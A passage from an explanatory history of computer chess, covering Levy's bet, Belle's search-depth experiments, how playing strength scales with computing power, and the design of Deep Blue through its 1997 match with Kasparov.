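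With time to think, Levy could exploit that limited depth. On 1 April 1977 he beat Chess 4.5 in 43 moves in Pittsburgh. Frey thought his style of play took clear advantage of the program's inability to plan far ahead. In December he beat Kaissa. The last match for the bet was against Chess 4.7 in Toronto in August 1978. According to Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)*, Levy won by 3.5 to 1.5, and with it the bet. He drew the first game, won the next two, lost the fourth and won the fifth. McCarthy had therefore missed his deadline too, although he had needed only a program that could beat one strong player.

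The Hitech report rates the early Chess 4 programs at about 1600 and Chess 4.6, which ran on a much faster computer, at about 1900. Chess 4.6 was a large improvement on Mac Hack from ten years earlier, but it was still about 300 points below master level.

### The Turing Award lecture

On 20 October 1975, the day after Levy's exhibition and at the same conference, Newell and Simon received the Turing Award. In their lecture, published as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), they hypothesized that intelligent systems solve problems by heuristic search. They argued that a system with limited resources cannot try everything, so its intelligence lies in choosing wisely what to try next. Chess was one of their main examples.

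They pointed to good evidence that grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches, while some programs explored a million. They said people can search so few branches because they recognise which moves are worth looking at. This claim has held up. It agrees with de Groot's master, who considered 44 positions, and the success of later chess programs doesn't affect it because it is about people.

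Newell and Simon also held that the amount a system searches does not show how intelligent it is. A task is a problem, they explained, because solving it without intelligence would take a great deal of search. This definition still stands. At the 3,600 positions per second that Chess 4.7 reached in 1978, a two-minute search covered more than 400,000 positions, which by their standard showed very little intelligence. The program still played well, which undercuts the argument they made with Shaw in 1958, when they expected a successful chess machine to reveal the core of human thought.

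Their judgment of brute force has not held up. They granted that nothing in the theory of chess ruled out good play by brute force, but experiments with large trees had produced "only modest results". They concluded that brute force was now "a much less promising direction" than when researchers first took up chess, and counted this among the important empirical findings of computer chess.

Newell and Simon had some grounds for doubting full-width search in 1975, because results up to then were modest and Chaos had beaten Chess 4.0 only a year earlier. But a full-width program won the tournament at the conference where they spoke, taking all four of its games, and sixteen months later its successor won the Minnesota Open. Newell and Simon had judged the method by its results on the computers of the day. Chess 4.5 won five games in California with the same program running on a faster machine,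 which suggested that its earlier weakness was partly due to a lack of computing power.

Some of their preference for selection survived inside full-width programs. In 1997 Marsland described a standard design with a full-width search for the first several plies, a selective search beyond it and a quiescence search at the end. One selective method he recommends is the null move, in which the program lets one side make two moves in a row and abandons the line if that side still stands badly. The program discards the line because a search has shown it is bad, instead of judging a move by its appearance as the old generators did.

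### Botvinnik's program

The most eminent supporter of selective search was Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion who directed a programming project in the Soviet Union through the 1970s and into the 1980s. He believed that a computer could reach grandmaster level only by playing as grandmasters do, examining a few moves in great depth and following plans. He was as well placed as anyone to supply the expert knowledge that earlier move generators may have lacked.

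In 1982 the Soviet Chess Federation invited Ken Thompson, co-designer of the brute-force machine Belle, to Moscow. Frederic Friedel, a friend of both Thompson and Botvinnik, went with him. Friedel (2020) recalls that Botvinnik's team could not show them a computer or a program, and instead explained how their method found Botvinnik's famous bishop sacrifice against José Raúl Capablanca in 1938.

Thompson then gave them a position from a 1913 game in which Alexander Alekhine sacrificed his queen and announced mate in ten. Friedel had quietly removed a white pawn, which turned the sacrifice into a losing blunder. Botvinnik noticed at once. His programmers worked through the position with pencil and paper and said their program would definitely find the queen sacrifice in under two minutes.

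Friedel concluded that the programmers had mainly been tuning the method to find the one famous move. He was a guest from the rival side, and he saw the programmers fail but did not see the program itself fail. Still, Botvinnik's project never produced a strong player, and putting a champion's judgment into rules proved much harder than searching more positions.

Hans Berliner also preferred selective search. He and Chris McConnell observe that no good player would consider more than 99 percent of the positions in a brute-force search. Berliner had worked on a selective alternative since 1972, and his group at Carnegie Mellon built Hitech in the 1980s to run it. They first ran the machine with ordinary alpha-beta search, and it played so well that they put the selective search aside.

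## How much playing strength more computing power buys

In the mid-1970s, Chess 4.5 sometimes played on a supercomputer about ten times as fast as its regular machine. *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) puts the gain at over 200 rating points, more than a full class. Only the speed changed, so the gain came from faster hardware. Later estimates mostly fall between 200 and 350 points for ten times the computing power. The gain shrinks as play gets stronger, though, and faster hardware explains only part of the improvement in chess programs.

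### Belle

Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built a machine called Belle at Bell Laboratories to make brute-force search faster. Thompson wrote the software and Condon designed the circuits.

An ordinary computer finds a rook's moves by stepping along the board one square at a time, using several instructions per step. Belle's final version, finished in 1980, had a transmitter circuit and a receiver circuit for each of the 64 squares, all working at once. The transmitter stored the piece on its square and signalled along the lines on which that piece could move, and the receiver picked up signals from pieces that could move to that square. Other circuits scored positions and stored the transposition table, and a small general-purpose computer coordinated all the circuits.

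Belle examined 160,000 positions per second, compared with about 3,500 for Chess 4.7 in 1978, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. *Belle Chess Hardware* (Condon and Thompson, 1988) describes the machine's advantage simply as speed. Belle cost $17,000, yet at the 1982 North American championship it beat Cray Blitz, a program running on a $10 million supercomputer.

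Belle's 1978 version searched 5,000 positions per second, so the final version was 32 times as fast. If each extra ply takes six times the work, that speedup adds a little under two plies. Thompson later recalled that Belle searched eight full plies easily and that "the other one", apparently the earlier version, probably searched six.

Hsu and colleagues date Belle's master-level play to 1982. The United States federation gave it the master title in 1983, with a rating of 2250, and the title won Thompson the first Fredkin prize for computer chess (Haworth and Heinz, *ken*, 2001). Six years earlier, Chess 4.6 had been about 350 points weaker.

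### Belle against itself

Chess programs differ in their code and chess knowledge as well as their speed, so comparing their ratings can't isolate the effect of searching deeper. Thompson avoided this problem by playing versions of Belle against each other that differed only in search depth. BELLE(4), for example, searched four plies. Each pairing played twenty games.

In the first experiment, each version of BELLE that searched three to seven plies played the version that searched one ply deeper. BELLE(3) took 4 of 20 points against BELLE(4), and BELLE(4) took 5.5 of 20 against BELLE(5). By the Elo formula, the deeper version was 241 points stronger in the first match and 168 in the second. The average over all five matches was 246 points per ply, with no sign of a decline at greater depths.

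The second experiment covered four to nine plies, and every version played every other, for 15 pairings and 300 games. The average gain was 217 points per ply, but this time the gains shrank once the ratings passed about 2000. Condon and Thompson compared the results with a rule proposed by Monroe Newborn, another chess programmer, that doubling a program's speed adds 100 points. By that rule, a ply that takes 5.5 times the work should add about 250 points. The prediction held between four and six plies, but ratings grew more slowly beyond that.

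A twenty-game match gives only a rough estimate of the difference in strength. BELLE(5)'s score of 14.5 out of 20 has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so its true advantage over BELLE(4) could have been anywhere from about 20 to 430 rating points. The average across all the matches is more reliable than any single result, but the apparent decline in gains at the top could be chance.

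Thompson also estimated how deep a machine would have to search to play like a world champion. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Kenneth Thompson* (2005), he recalled "really fake-y back of the envelope calculations" from the early 1980s that gave 12 or 13 plies. He said a machine searching that deep would compete for the title but might not win it. There is little evidence that he said so at the time. His interviewer remembered him extrapolating from computing power to ratings in that period, but Condon and Thompson's 1983 account left "any major conclusions" to the reader.

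The estimate seems to allow for shrinking gains. Belle searched eight plies and was 535 points below Bobby Fischer's best rating of 2785. Closing that gap in four or five more plies would take only 107 to 134 points per ply, about half the average gain Thompson had measured.

### Diminishing returns

Other programmers repeated the experiment during the next fifteen years and mostly found gains of about 200 points per ply. Hitech, the Carnegie Mellon machine, gained 195 points, and Lotech, a version with some of its chess knowledge removed, gained 232. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, reviewed these studies and concluded that none had played enough games to show whether the gains were shrinking. He estimated that this would take a match of at least 1,000 games.

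Heinz then ran such matches himself with Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time. He first checked that his opening book was fair by having two identical versions play 2,500 games, in which White scored 51.4 percent. Then he played seven matches, 14,650 games in all, in which one side searched a single ply deeper than the other. Four of them went as follows:

| Depths in plies | Deeper side's wins | Draws | Deeper side's losses | Rating gain |
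|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56% | 31% | 13% | 159 |
| 8 against 7 | 49% | 40% | 11% | 137 |
| 10 against 9 | 41% | 48% | 10% | 112 |
| 12 against 11 | 36% | 52% | 12% | 84 |

The gain from searching one ply deeper was largest, at 169 points, for seven plies against six, and it fell with each deeper match. Heinz found with 95 percent confidence that the extra ply was worth less in the deeper matches than in the shallower ones, but could not determine exactly how much less. The deeper-searching side lost about as often at every depth, but it won fewer games and drew more as depth increased.

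That is to be expected near the top of the scale. Regan notes that nearly everyone believes chess is a draw with best play. If it is, a program can win only when its opponent makes a mistake. As both sides search deeper, they make fewer mistakes that a program could exploit by searching one more ply.

Much higher up the scale, more computing power adds very little playing strength. Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, tested Stockfish 8, a leading program released in 2016, against copies of itself with half the computing power, and repeated the halving twelve times. At the top, the program searched 17.5 million positions per move and had a rating of 3302. The first halving lowered the rating by 14 points, and the first four together lowered it by only 97. At the bottom, where the program searched a few thousand positions per move, a single halving lowered the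 rating by 200 to 335 points. The steps are noisy, since some matches had only 100 games, but the overall pattern is too strong to be noise.

Where the curve flattens depends on the program. In a similar test in 2013, Houdini 3 gained at least 70 points per doubling until it was searching about 4 million positions per move. Stockfish 8's gain had fallen well below 70 points by about 1 million positions per move.

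These findings seem to conflict with the results of faster machines in the 1980s. Hsu and colleagues write that the gains tapered off seriously beyond eight plies in Belle's tests, but not in later machines. Hitech and Deep Thought, the machine Hsu's group built before Deep Blue, both played well above the level that Belle's curve predicted for their speed. Hsu and colleagues were unsure why, but suggested that Belle had not been tuned for greater speed, that later programs added selective search to full-width search, and that deep searchers may need different chess knowledge.

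All three explanations involve changing the program. A fixed program gains less and less from extra speed, but programmers kept rewriting their programs to suit faster computers. Each new version at first gained more from extra speed than the one it replaced, so a plot of strength against speed looks straighter across successive programs than for any single program.

### The estimates in one unit

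Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, worked from that record instead of from self-play. (Neil Thompson is an MIT researcher, not the designer of Belle.) They collected the ratings and speeds of chess programs from Bernstein's in 1957 to Komodo 13.1 in 2019. Up to 2006 the ratings came from games against people, and after that from games between computers. A straight line fitted to 31 of these programs gives

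rating = 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(positions per second)

so every tenfold increase in speed goes with 242 more points. For Belle, at 160,000 positions per second, the line gives 2337, not far from its actual 2250. For Chess 4.7 it gives about 1940. The typical error is 180 points, however, so the line is a poor guide to any single program.

This estimate can be compared with the others by treating a tenfold increase as about 3.32 doublings. The table converts the estimates per ply using an assumed sixfold increase in work for each extra ply, or about 2.58 doublings.

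| Estimate | How obtained | Points per doubling | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn's rule | tournament results | 100 | 332 |
| Belle, first experiment | self-play | 95 | 316 |
| Belle, second experiment | self-play | 84 | 279 |
| TechMate, 1988 | self-play | 156 | 518 |
| Zugzwang, 1994 | self-play | 109 | 362 |
| Hsu and colleagues, 200 per ply | self-play and games with people | 77 | 257 |
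| Thompson and colleagues | ratings of 31 programs | 73 | 242 |
| Deep Blue team's planning figure | engineering estimate | 60 | 200 |
| Stockfish 8, fastest four steps | self-play | 24 | 81 |
| Stockfish 8, slowest three steps | self-play | 271 | 900 |

Most self-play estimates from the 1980s and 1990s are higher than estimates that involve other opponents. Self-play seems to exaggerate differences because two copies of a program share the same blind spots, and the copy that searches deeper sees everything the other sees and more. Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) reports that Stockfish 13 was 631 points stronger than Stockfish 3 in the Stockfish team's own tests, but 379 points stronger in a rating list that included many other programs.

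Hsu and colleagues describe 200 rating points per ply as "close to 100 rating points" per doubling of speed, but if each ply takes six times the work, the gain is 77 points per doubling, or 257 per tenfold increase. The Deep Blue team's planning figure, which Thompson and colleagues quote, is lower, at 200 points per tenfold increase. To gain 500 points, a designer would need a machine about 90 times as fast at 257 points per tenfold increase, but over 300 times as fast at 200.

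### Why multiplying the speed only adds points

Part of the reason is how the search tree grows. If each ply multiplies the work by six, a computer that does C times the work searches log C / log 6 plies deeper. Six times the speed adds one ply, 36 times adds two, and 216 times adds three. If each ply then adds about the same number of rating points, each equal gain in rating requires multiplying the computing power by the same factor. The steady gain per ply is an observation that the mathematics doesn't guarantee, and Heinz's matches show that it eventually fails.

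The other part lies in the Elo scale, which is itself logarithmic. A player with a 400-point lead expects to score ten points for each one the opponent scores, and with an 800-point lead, a hundred. At 242 points per tenfold increase, a player with ten times the computing power of its opponent expects about four points for each one the opponent scores, or 80 percent of the total. With twice the computing power, it expects about 60 percent. Measured by results, the returns therefore look better than "linear" suggests.

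Thompson and colleagues also estimate that 1 percent more computing power raises a chess rating by 0.05 percent, which they read as strongly diminishing returns. That figure is hard to interpret because ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change the percentage without changing any expected score.

Chess programs still improved steadily because computing power grew exponentially. Thompson and colleagues found that the programs' speed rose by an average of 38 percent a year. At 242 points per tenfold increase, that should add about 34 rating points a year, and ratings actually rose by 37.6.

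### Hardware or better programs

That comparison makes hardware look responsible for almost all the improvement, and Thompson and colleagues report that computing power explains 88 percent of the variation in ratings. But that figure doesn't separate the effect of hardware from that of software. Programs and computers improved over the same decades, so faster computers usually also ran better programs, and a regression on speed alone attributes the gains from both to speed. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge this in their conclusion, where they credit computing power together with "the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

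An early test suggests that a better search method can substitute for a large increase in computing power. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, cites the test, in which a program with quiescence search played as well as one without it that searched four plies deeper. Quiescence search makes a program examine two to four times as many positions, while four more plies can take up to a thousand times as many.

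Running new programs at old speeds better separates the effects of hardware and software. In Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Stockfish 8 reached Garry Kasparov's level on a simulated 1994 home computer with a 486 processor. In a later post, Hippke matched the speeds to old computers more carefully and moved the date to 1997, the year Kasparov lost to Deep Blue. Home computers running the programs of their day did not reach that level until about 2006, so better software was worth about ten years of hardware progress.

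By Hippke's figures, Stockfish 8 needs to search roughly 80,000 positions per move to play at Kasparov's level, whereas Deep Blue searched about 40 billion. The comparison is a little unfair to Deep Blue, because Stockfish uses more of its computation to decide which positions to skip, and because ratings from computer lists do not match human ratings exactly. Hippke also ran Stockfish only on newer computers, with more memory than a 1990s machine would have had. These problems are far too small to explain a factor of about half a million.

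Hippke also ran the reverse test, putting old programs on new computers. Rebel 6, a descendant of a program that had won a world championship in 1992, lost all 1,000 games against a current Stockfish, so Hippke could not tell how far behind it was. He then matched Stockfish 3, from 2013, against Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed 32 times the computing power to draw level. Good home computers had become only about eight times as fast in those years, and an eightfold speed-up gained Stockfish 3 189 points. That is half of the 379-point gap in the general rating list, or 30 percent of the 631-point gap in self-play. On these figures, better programs account for 50 to 70 percent of the improvement, at least in the very fast games Hippke tested.

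How much playing strength more computing power adds depends on the level of play. A faster computer would have helped a weak program of the 1990s a great deal, because its strength was still rising steeply with computing power. But no realistic speed-up would bring that program to the level of a modern one, because the gains would level off first. Hardware therefore looks more important for reaching the strength of 1997, and software for reaching the strength of today.

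The two causes are also hard to separate completely. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, pointed out that programmers used large computers to produce some of the knowledge in modern programs, such as endgame tables and learned rules. Even at 1997 speeds, Stockfish benefits from computing that nobody could have afforded in 1997, so Hippke's ten years probably overstate what better ideas alone would have achieved.

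Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found a similar balance across six areas of computing, including chess. Gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware, or a third to a half of the total. Given this and Hippke's tests, the 88 percent figure is a bad estimate of hardware's share of the gains, though it is still a reasonable estimate of how well speed predicts strength.

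### Forecasting the champion

According to Heinz, James Gillogly and Newborn independently published the first charts of chess programs' strength against computing power in 1978. David Levy later plotted the best programs' ratings against the year. People extended the lines on such charts to make forecasts, a habit Levy mocked in 1997 as the "meta-science of prediction in computer chess".

Extrapolating from past ratings worked rather well. Mac Hack had a rating of about 1440 in 1967 and Chess 4.6 had one of about 1900 in 1977, an increase of 46 points a year. At that pace, a program would have gained the remaining 885 points to Fischer's best rating in 19 years, by 1996. The estimate depends on the starting rating, and using Mac Hack's first provisional rating of 1239 gives 66 points a year and a program at Fischer's level by about 1990. Even that is only seven years before Deep Blue's victory,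 while Simon's forecast was thirty years too early.

Simon had no ratings to extrapolate from in 1957 and had to rely on his judgment. The later trend line shows a much slower climb than he expected. On that line, a program as fast as Bernstein's, which searched about five positions per second, has a rating of about 1250. If its speed had grown 38 percent a year, it would have been 25 times as fast after ten years and gained about 340 points, but it needed more than 1,500 to meet his expectation.

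Designers could also forecast the speed they needed. Deep Thought was about 350 points weaker than Kasparov when it lost an exhibition match to him in 1989. Hsu and colleagues added 200 points to the gap because Kasparov had studied the machine's games, for a total of 550 points, or about three plies. Searching three plies deeper takes 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times the work. Deep Thought searched 700,000 positions per second, so a machine equal to Kasparov would need to search at least 150 million. Deep Blue averaged 200 million in 1997.

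Ken Thompson's recollected estimate is almost the same. Searching four plies deeper than Belle's eight would take 1,296 times Belle's speed, or about 207 million positions per second. Deep Blue's full-width search did reach about 12 plies. The close agreement is partly luck, because Deep Blue also followed forcing lines much deeper and had far more chess knowledge than Belle.

People who relied on their knowledge of the game made worse predictions. In 1988 Kasparov said that no computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, but Deep Thought beat one in a tournament that same year. Computers' progress was unusually smooth. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds that their ratings rose in a roughly straight line, with no jump equal to ten or more years of normal progress. The largest jump, in 2008, was worth four years, and Hippke suspects it came from the particular rating list used.

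Forecasting the date also requires an estimate of how quickly machines get faster, because someone has to build and pay for them. Between Belle in 1980 and Deep Blue in 1997, the top speed grew about 52 percent a year, faster than the long-run average of 38 percent. At the average rate, a machine would not have reached Deep Blue's speed until about 2002. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of chess computers peaked with Deep Blue and then fell, so IBM's spending probably brought the date forward by several years.

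The trend line also left out much of what decides a match. A rating averages results against many opponents, but a challenger in a match can study one opponent's weaknesses. In 1984 Levy beat Cray Blitz 4–0, although Hsu describes the two as comparable in strength. Hsu blames the loss on gaps in the program's chess knowledge, which Levy exploited, and its poor ability to learn during the match. Ratings also depend on the time allowed. Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, lost 4.5–1.5 to a program on a personal computer in fast games but beat it 1.5–0.5 at normal speed.

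The Deep Blue team learned the same lesson in its first match against Kasparov, in 1996. The score was level after four games, but Kasparov then found the machine's weaknesses and won the last two easily. Hsu concluded that speed alone "apparently didn't suffice". For the rematch, his team put chess knowledge ahead of speed in designing the new chip, and made sure it could adjust how the program evaluated positions between games.

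## Deep Blue and the 1997 match

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chess chip, had at first put speed ahead of chess knowledge. As a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, he worked out from Ken Thompson's tests of Belle that searching four more plies might be enough to reach the world champion's level. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), Hsu recalls wondering what a Belle a thousand times faster could do. He and his office mate agreed that it would be very interesting but would probably not beat the champion. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, it averaged about 800 times Belle's speed, but by then Hsu's team was spending most of its time on chess knowledge.

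### From ChipTest to Deep Blue

Hans Berliner's Hitech machine generated its moves with 64 chips, one for each square. In June 1985 Hsu concluded that a single chip could do the job. He started from Belle's design and looked for ways to shrink it. For example, Belle used memory to record which moves it had already tried, while Hsu's chip worked this out from the last move searched, which required almost no hardware. The design took six months. The chip could process up to two million moves per second, ten times as many as Hitech's array, according to *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990).

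Thomas Anantharaman, another student, had written a toy chess program that searched 50,000 positions per second with Hsu's chip attached. The students decided to enter the 1986 North American computer championship, which was seven weeks away. To finish in time, Hsu left castling and repeated positions out of the new hardware and had the host computer handle them in the first few plies. The students built the machine, ChipTest, from spare parts worth at most $1,000, and it scored half the available points. A year later, with the hardware working properly, it won the championship with a perfect score and beat Cray Blitz, the reigning world computer champion.

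Its successor, Deep Thought, tied for first place in a strong tournament at Long Beach, California, in 1988, where it beat Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title. By the summer of 1990 it had scored 50 percent in ten tournament games against grandmasters. The team set many of its roughly 120 evaluation parameters automatically, by finding the values that best matched the moves masters chose in 900 sample games.

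IBM hired three members of the team, including Hsu and Murray Campbell, to build a faster machine. In 1990 Hsu and his co-authors predicted that the next machine would search a billion positions per second to a depth of 14 or 15 plies and play about 500 points above Kasparov's best rating, perhaps as soon as 1992. Kasparov replied that such a machine might beat most grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!"

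The next machine to meet Kasparov came in 1996. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, list the whole line:

| Machine | First played | Chess processors | Positions per second | Groups of evaluation features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChipTest | 1986 | 1 | 50,000 | 1 |
| ChipTest, improved | 1987 | 1 | 400,000 | 1 |
| Deep Thought | 1988 | 2 to 6 | 700,000 to 2 million | 4 |
| Deep Thought 2 | 1991 | 14 to 24 | 4 to 7 million | 4 |
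| Deep Blue, first version | 1996 | 216 | 50 to 100 million | 32 |
| Deep Blue, second version | 1997 | 480 | 100 to 200 million | 38 |

The 1996 machine improved on Deep Thought 2 as much in chess knowledge as in speed. The older machine's circuits could not recognise, for instance, that an endgame is much more likely to be drawn when each side has one bishop and the two stand on squares of opposite colours. The team added such knowledge in software, which slowed the machine and caused errors in how the software and hardware worked together. Hsu therefore spent three years designing a chip that held a complete chess program, including the evaluation function. The first chips arrived in September 1995 with faults, and the corrected ones came in January 1996, a month before the first match with Kasparov.

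### One move through the 1997 machine

The 1997 Deep Blue was an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors, one acting as master and the other 29 as workers. Each processor controlled 16 chess chips. White's 37th move in the second game, the most disputed of the match, is a good example for tracing how the machine chose its moves, because Campbell and colleagues later used the position as a test case.

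Early in a game, Deep Blue did not always need a full search. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin wrote most of its opening book with help from three other grandmasters. The book covered about 4,000 positions, and Deep Blue checked every one overnight. When the book ran out, Deep Blue used an "extended book", a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games. This gave a bonus of up to half a pawn to moves that strong players had chosen often, recently and successfully. For example, Deep Blue preferred a move with a 10-point bonus unless the search scored another move more than 10 points higher.

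By move 37 the books no longer covered the position. The master first set a time target, roughly the time left divided by the number of moves still to play before the next time limit. It then worked out a value for each evaluation feature to suit the position and loaded these values into the chips. Loading took noticeable time, so the master did this only once per move, and some values could be out of date in lines where, for example, the queens were exchanged.

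Hsu (1999) describes a 12-ply search divided into three layers. The master searched the first four plies, which produced about a thousand positions. The 30 processors, including the master, searched four plies further, which produced about a thousand times as many. The chips searched the last four plies and ran the quiescence search. The software therefore controlled two thirds of the depth while handling less than 1 percent of the positions.

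Each chip's move generator used a version of Belle's 64 signalling circuits, one for each square. To find a capture, another circuit picked out the most valuable enemy piece that any signal reached. That square then sent signals back in every direction, and the circuit picked out the least valuable piece that could make the capture. If a pawn and a queen could both take a rook, the chip tried the pawn first. It tried captures before other moves, and among the others it tried moves towards the centre first. This gave alpha-beta a fairly good move order with almost no extra computation. The chip checked whether a move was legal only after making it, by looking at whether the opponent could take the king.

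At the bottom of the search, each Deep Blue chip first ran a "fast evaluation", which took one clock cycle to add up the largest factors, mainly the value of each piece on its square. If the score was so high or so low that the position could not affect the choice of move, the chip stopped there. Otherwise it ran the "slow evaluation", which scanned the board one file (column) at a time and took 11 cycles. In deep searches, only about 15 percent of positions needed the slow evaluation. A position took about ten cycles on average, and a cycle lasted 40 to 50 billionths of a second, so each chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions per second.

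The slow evaluation contained most of the roughly 8,000 features. One table scored rooks on files. For each file, the chip checked whether there was an enemy pawn, which of four kinds of obstacle the rook faced, whether the rook's own side had a pawn there, how central the file was on a scale of four levels, and whether that side had zero, one or two rooks on it. That makes 2 × 4 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 192 cases for each colour, each with its own value and instructions on how much to add if the file led towards the enemy king.

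Beginners learn to put rooks on open files, but the opponent can then exchange them. Benjamin had pointed out, as chess books seldom do, that it is sometimes better to line the rooks up behind a pawn that can open the file later, and wait. Hsu's new chip credited a rook with about half the value of an open file when the pawn in front of it could capture an enemy pawn.

A chip returned only whether a position's score was above or below a test value, so the host processor had to repeat the search with different test values when it needed an exact score. The chips also had no transposition table. If a chip's search ran past 8,000 positions, the host could stop it and split the work in software. The software also used endgame databases, which covered every position with five or fewer pieces and some with six. They barely mattered against Kasparov, since only the fourth game of the 1997 match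 came near needing them.

### Following forced lines deeper

A fixed-depth search counts every move as one ply, even the only good reply to a check, which involves almost no choice. At the 1986 championship, Hsu noticed two rival programs playing into a line of forced moves whose outcome was beyond the search depth of both, so the one that came out ahead did so by luck. He proposed the singular extension, in which the program searches deeper whenever one reply is clearly better than all the others. In one game, this let the team's machine announce a forced mate within 19 moves.

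A program that added two plies for every forcing move and forced reply might never finish its search. The team solved this with a scheme called "dual credit with delayed extensions", first built for Deep Thought 2. A forced reply earns its side credit, measured in quarters of a ply. When a side's credit exceeds two plies, the program extends the search by enough whole plies to bring the credit back to two or below.

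Suppose White begins a series of checks with six plies of search left, Black has one good reply to each, and each reply earns Black 1.5 plies of credit.

| Check and reply | Black's credit after the reply | Plies added | Credit left | Search left, in plies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Second | 3.0 | 1 | 2.0 | 3 |
| Third | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Fourth | 3.0 | 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
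| Fifth | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Sixth | 3.0 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 |

White's seventh check uses up the last ply. The search has followed the checks for 13 plies instead of six, and quiescence search can still go further. A single check adds no extra depth, because an ordinary search continues past it anyway.

The scheme is "dual" because it tracks credit separately for White and Black. Both sides are often forced in the line of best play, and shared credit would build up so fast that the search would become unmanageably large. When one side uses credit to extend the search, the other loses the same amount. A side also earns no credit for a reply that leaves it worse off than it could be elsewhere in the tree, so the program does not search deeper in lines that a player would avoid.

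The software had several ways of recognising a forced move. It gave the most credit when only one move was legal, and less when two or three moves were about equally good. To detect a threat, it let one side pass and checked whether that side then lost quickly. These checks required extra searching, which the team accepted. In the position from the second game, a single-processor version of the machine with 24 chips searched every line at least eight plies deep in software at its 12-ply stage. The longest software line reached 23 plies, and the chips extended it by an estimated 6 to 16 plies, for a total of 29 to 39.

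### Speed and depth

Most accounts, including IBM's *Deep Blue*, put the machine's speed at 200 million positions per second, which Campbell and colleagues give as the typical speed in quiet positions. The average was about 100 million in positions full of forcing moves, and 126 million across all searches longer than a minute in the 1997 match. The highest sustained speed in the match was 330 million.

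In theory the 480 chips could have searched about a billion positions per second, the figure forecast in 1990. They fell far short because alpha-beta search is hard to divide among processors. The program must search the first move in a position before it knows how much of the rest it can skip, so many chips had to wait. The forced lines also made some jobs far longer than others, and the master processor could not hand out work fast enough. On the version with 24 chips, the search ran 18 times as fast as on one chip in quiet positions but only 7 times as fast in tactical ones. From indirect evidence, Campbell and colleagues estimated the full machine's efficiency at about 12 percent in quiet positions and 8 percent in tactical ones, which means the 480 chips did as much useful work as about 38 to 58 fully efficient chips.

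At 126 million positions per second, Deep Blue examined about 23 billion positions in three minutes. With perfect move ordering and 35 moves in each position, alpha-beta needs 2 × 35^6 − 1, or about 3.7 billion, to search 12 plies. Deep Blue therefore examined about six times the minimum, which is roughly how much each extra ply multiplies the search on average. Much of the excess must have gone on quiescence search and extended lines. The minimum is only a rough benchmark, because a transposition table can take a search below it.

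Campbell and colleagues estimated from the match timings that a three-minute search reached an average full-width depth of 12.2 plies. That matches Thompson's forecast of 12 or 13 plies, but Deep Blue typically gave up two plies of full-width search to make time for its extensions. Without them, it would have reached about 14.

At the lower speed, Deep Blue searched about 280,000 times as many positions per move as Stockfish 8 needed to match Kasparov, rather than half a million times as many. The lower speed also makes the 1990 forecast look worse. Running at an eighth of the planned speed should have reduced the machine's predicted 500-point lead over Kasparov by about 180 to 230 points, to about 300. Its result in 1997 put it about 60 points ahead.

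### The two matches

Kasparov's scores, game by game, were:

| Match | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Kasparov | Deep Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, February 1996 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| New York, May 1997 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | 2½ | 3½ |

In the first game in Philadelphia, Kasparov became the first reigning world champion to lose to a computer under tournament conditions. After his strong finish there, most experts expected him to score at least four points out of six in the rematch as well, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997).

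Kasparov's team did not know how much Deep Blue had changed. Before the 1996 match, the 24-chip version had lost 0–2 to the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, which helped persuade the IBM team to hire him as a consultant. Before the 1997 match, he played against the machine every day, taking back moves until he found how to punish its mistakes. Hsu's group then added features to the new chip to address these weaknesses. Gerald Tesauro, an IBM researcher known for a backgammon program, used a learning method to check the weights for the pawns that shelter the king. He found that they were too low, and the team raised them shortly before the match.

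Kasparov won the first game with what he considered anti-computer chess. He played slowly, avoided early fights and waited for the machine to misjudge a position. Hsu said later that the team had raised the king-safety weights so far that many scores hit their maximum, and Deep Blue could no longer distinguish a bad king position from a terrible one. He blamed this for Deep Blue's strange choice in that game to weaken the pawns in front of its own king.

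### The second game

In the second game Kasparov, playing Black, chose a closed position, with pawns blocking the lines, because computers usually handled these badly. Deep Blue lined up its heavy pieces on a file that was still closed and could choose when to open it, while Kasparov could only defend. Campbell and colleagues write that Deep Blue's rule about rooks behind pawns was critically important in this game.

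At move 37 Deep Blue could have won material by advancing its queen, and Kasparov expected it to. Its search first rated the queen move highest, but the score fell as it looked deeper and found that Kasparov would get active play in return. After searching for about 15 minutes instead of the usual three, it chose a quiet bishop move, Be4, which kept its advantage without allowing that play. In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, Kasparov wrote that the refusal to grab material showed "a very human sense of danger".

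Kasparov resigned eight moves later. Overnight, chess players on the internet concluded that he could have forced a draw with repeated checks, though Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* calls the final position only "possibly drawn". Kasparov had trusted the machine not to allow such an escape. He said it was the first time he had resigned a drawn game.

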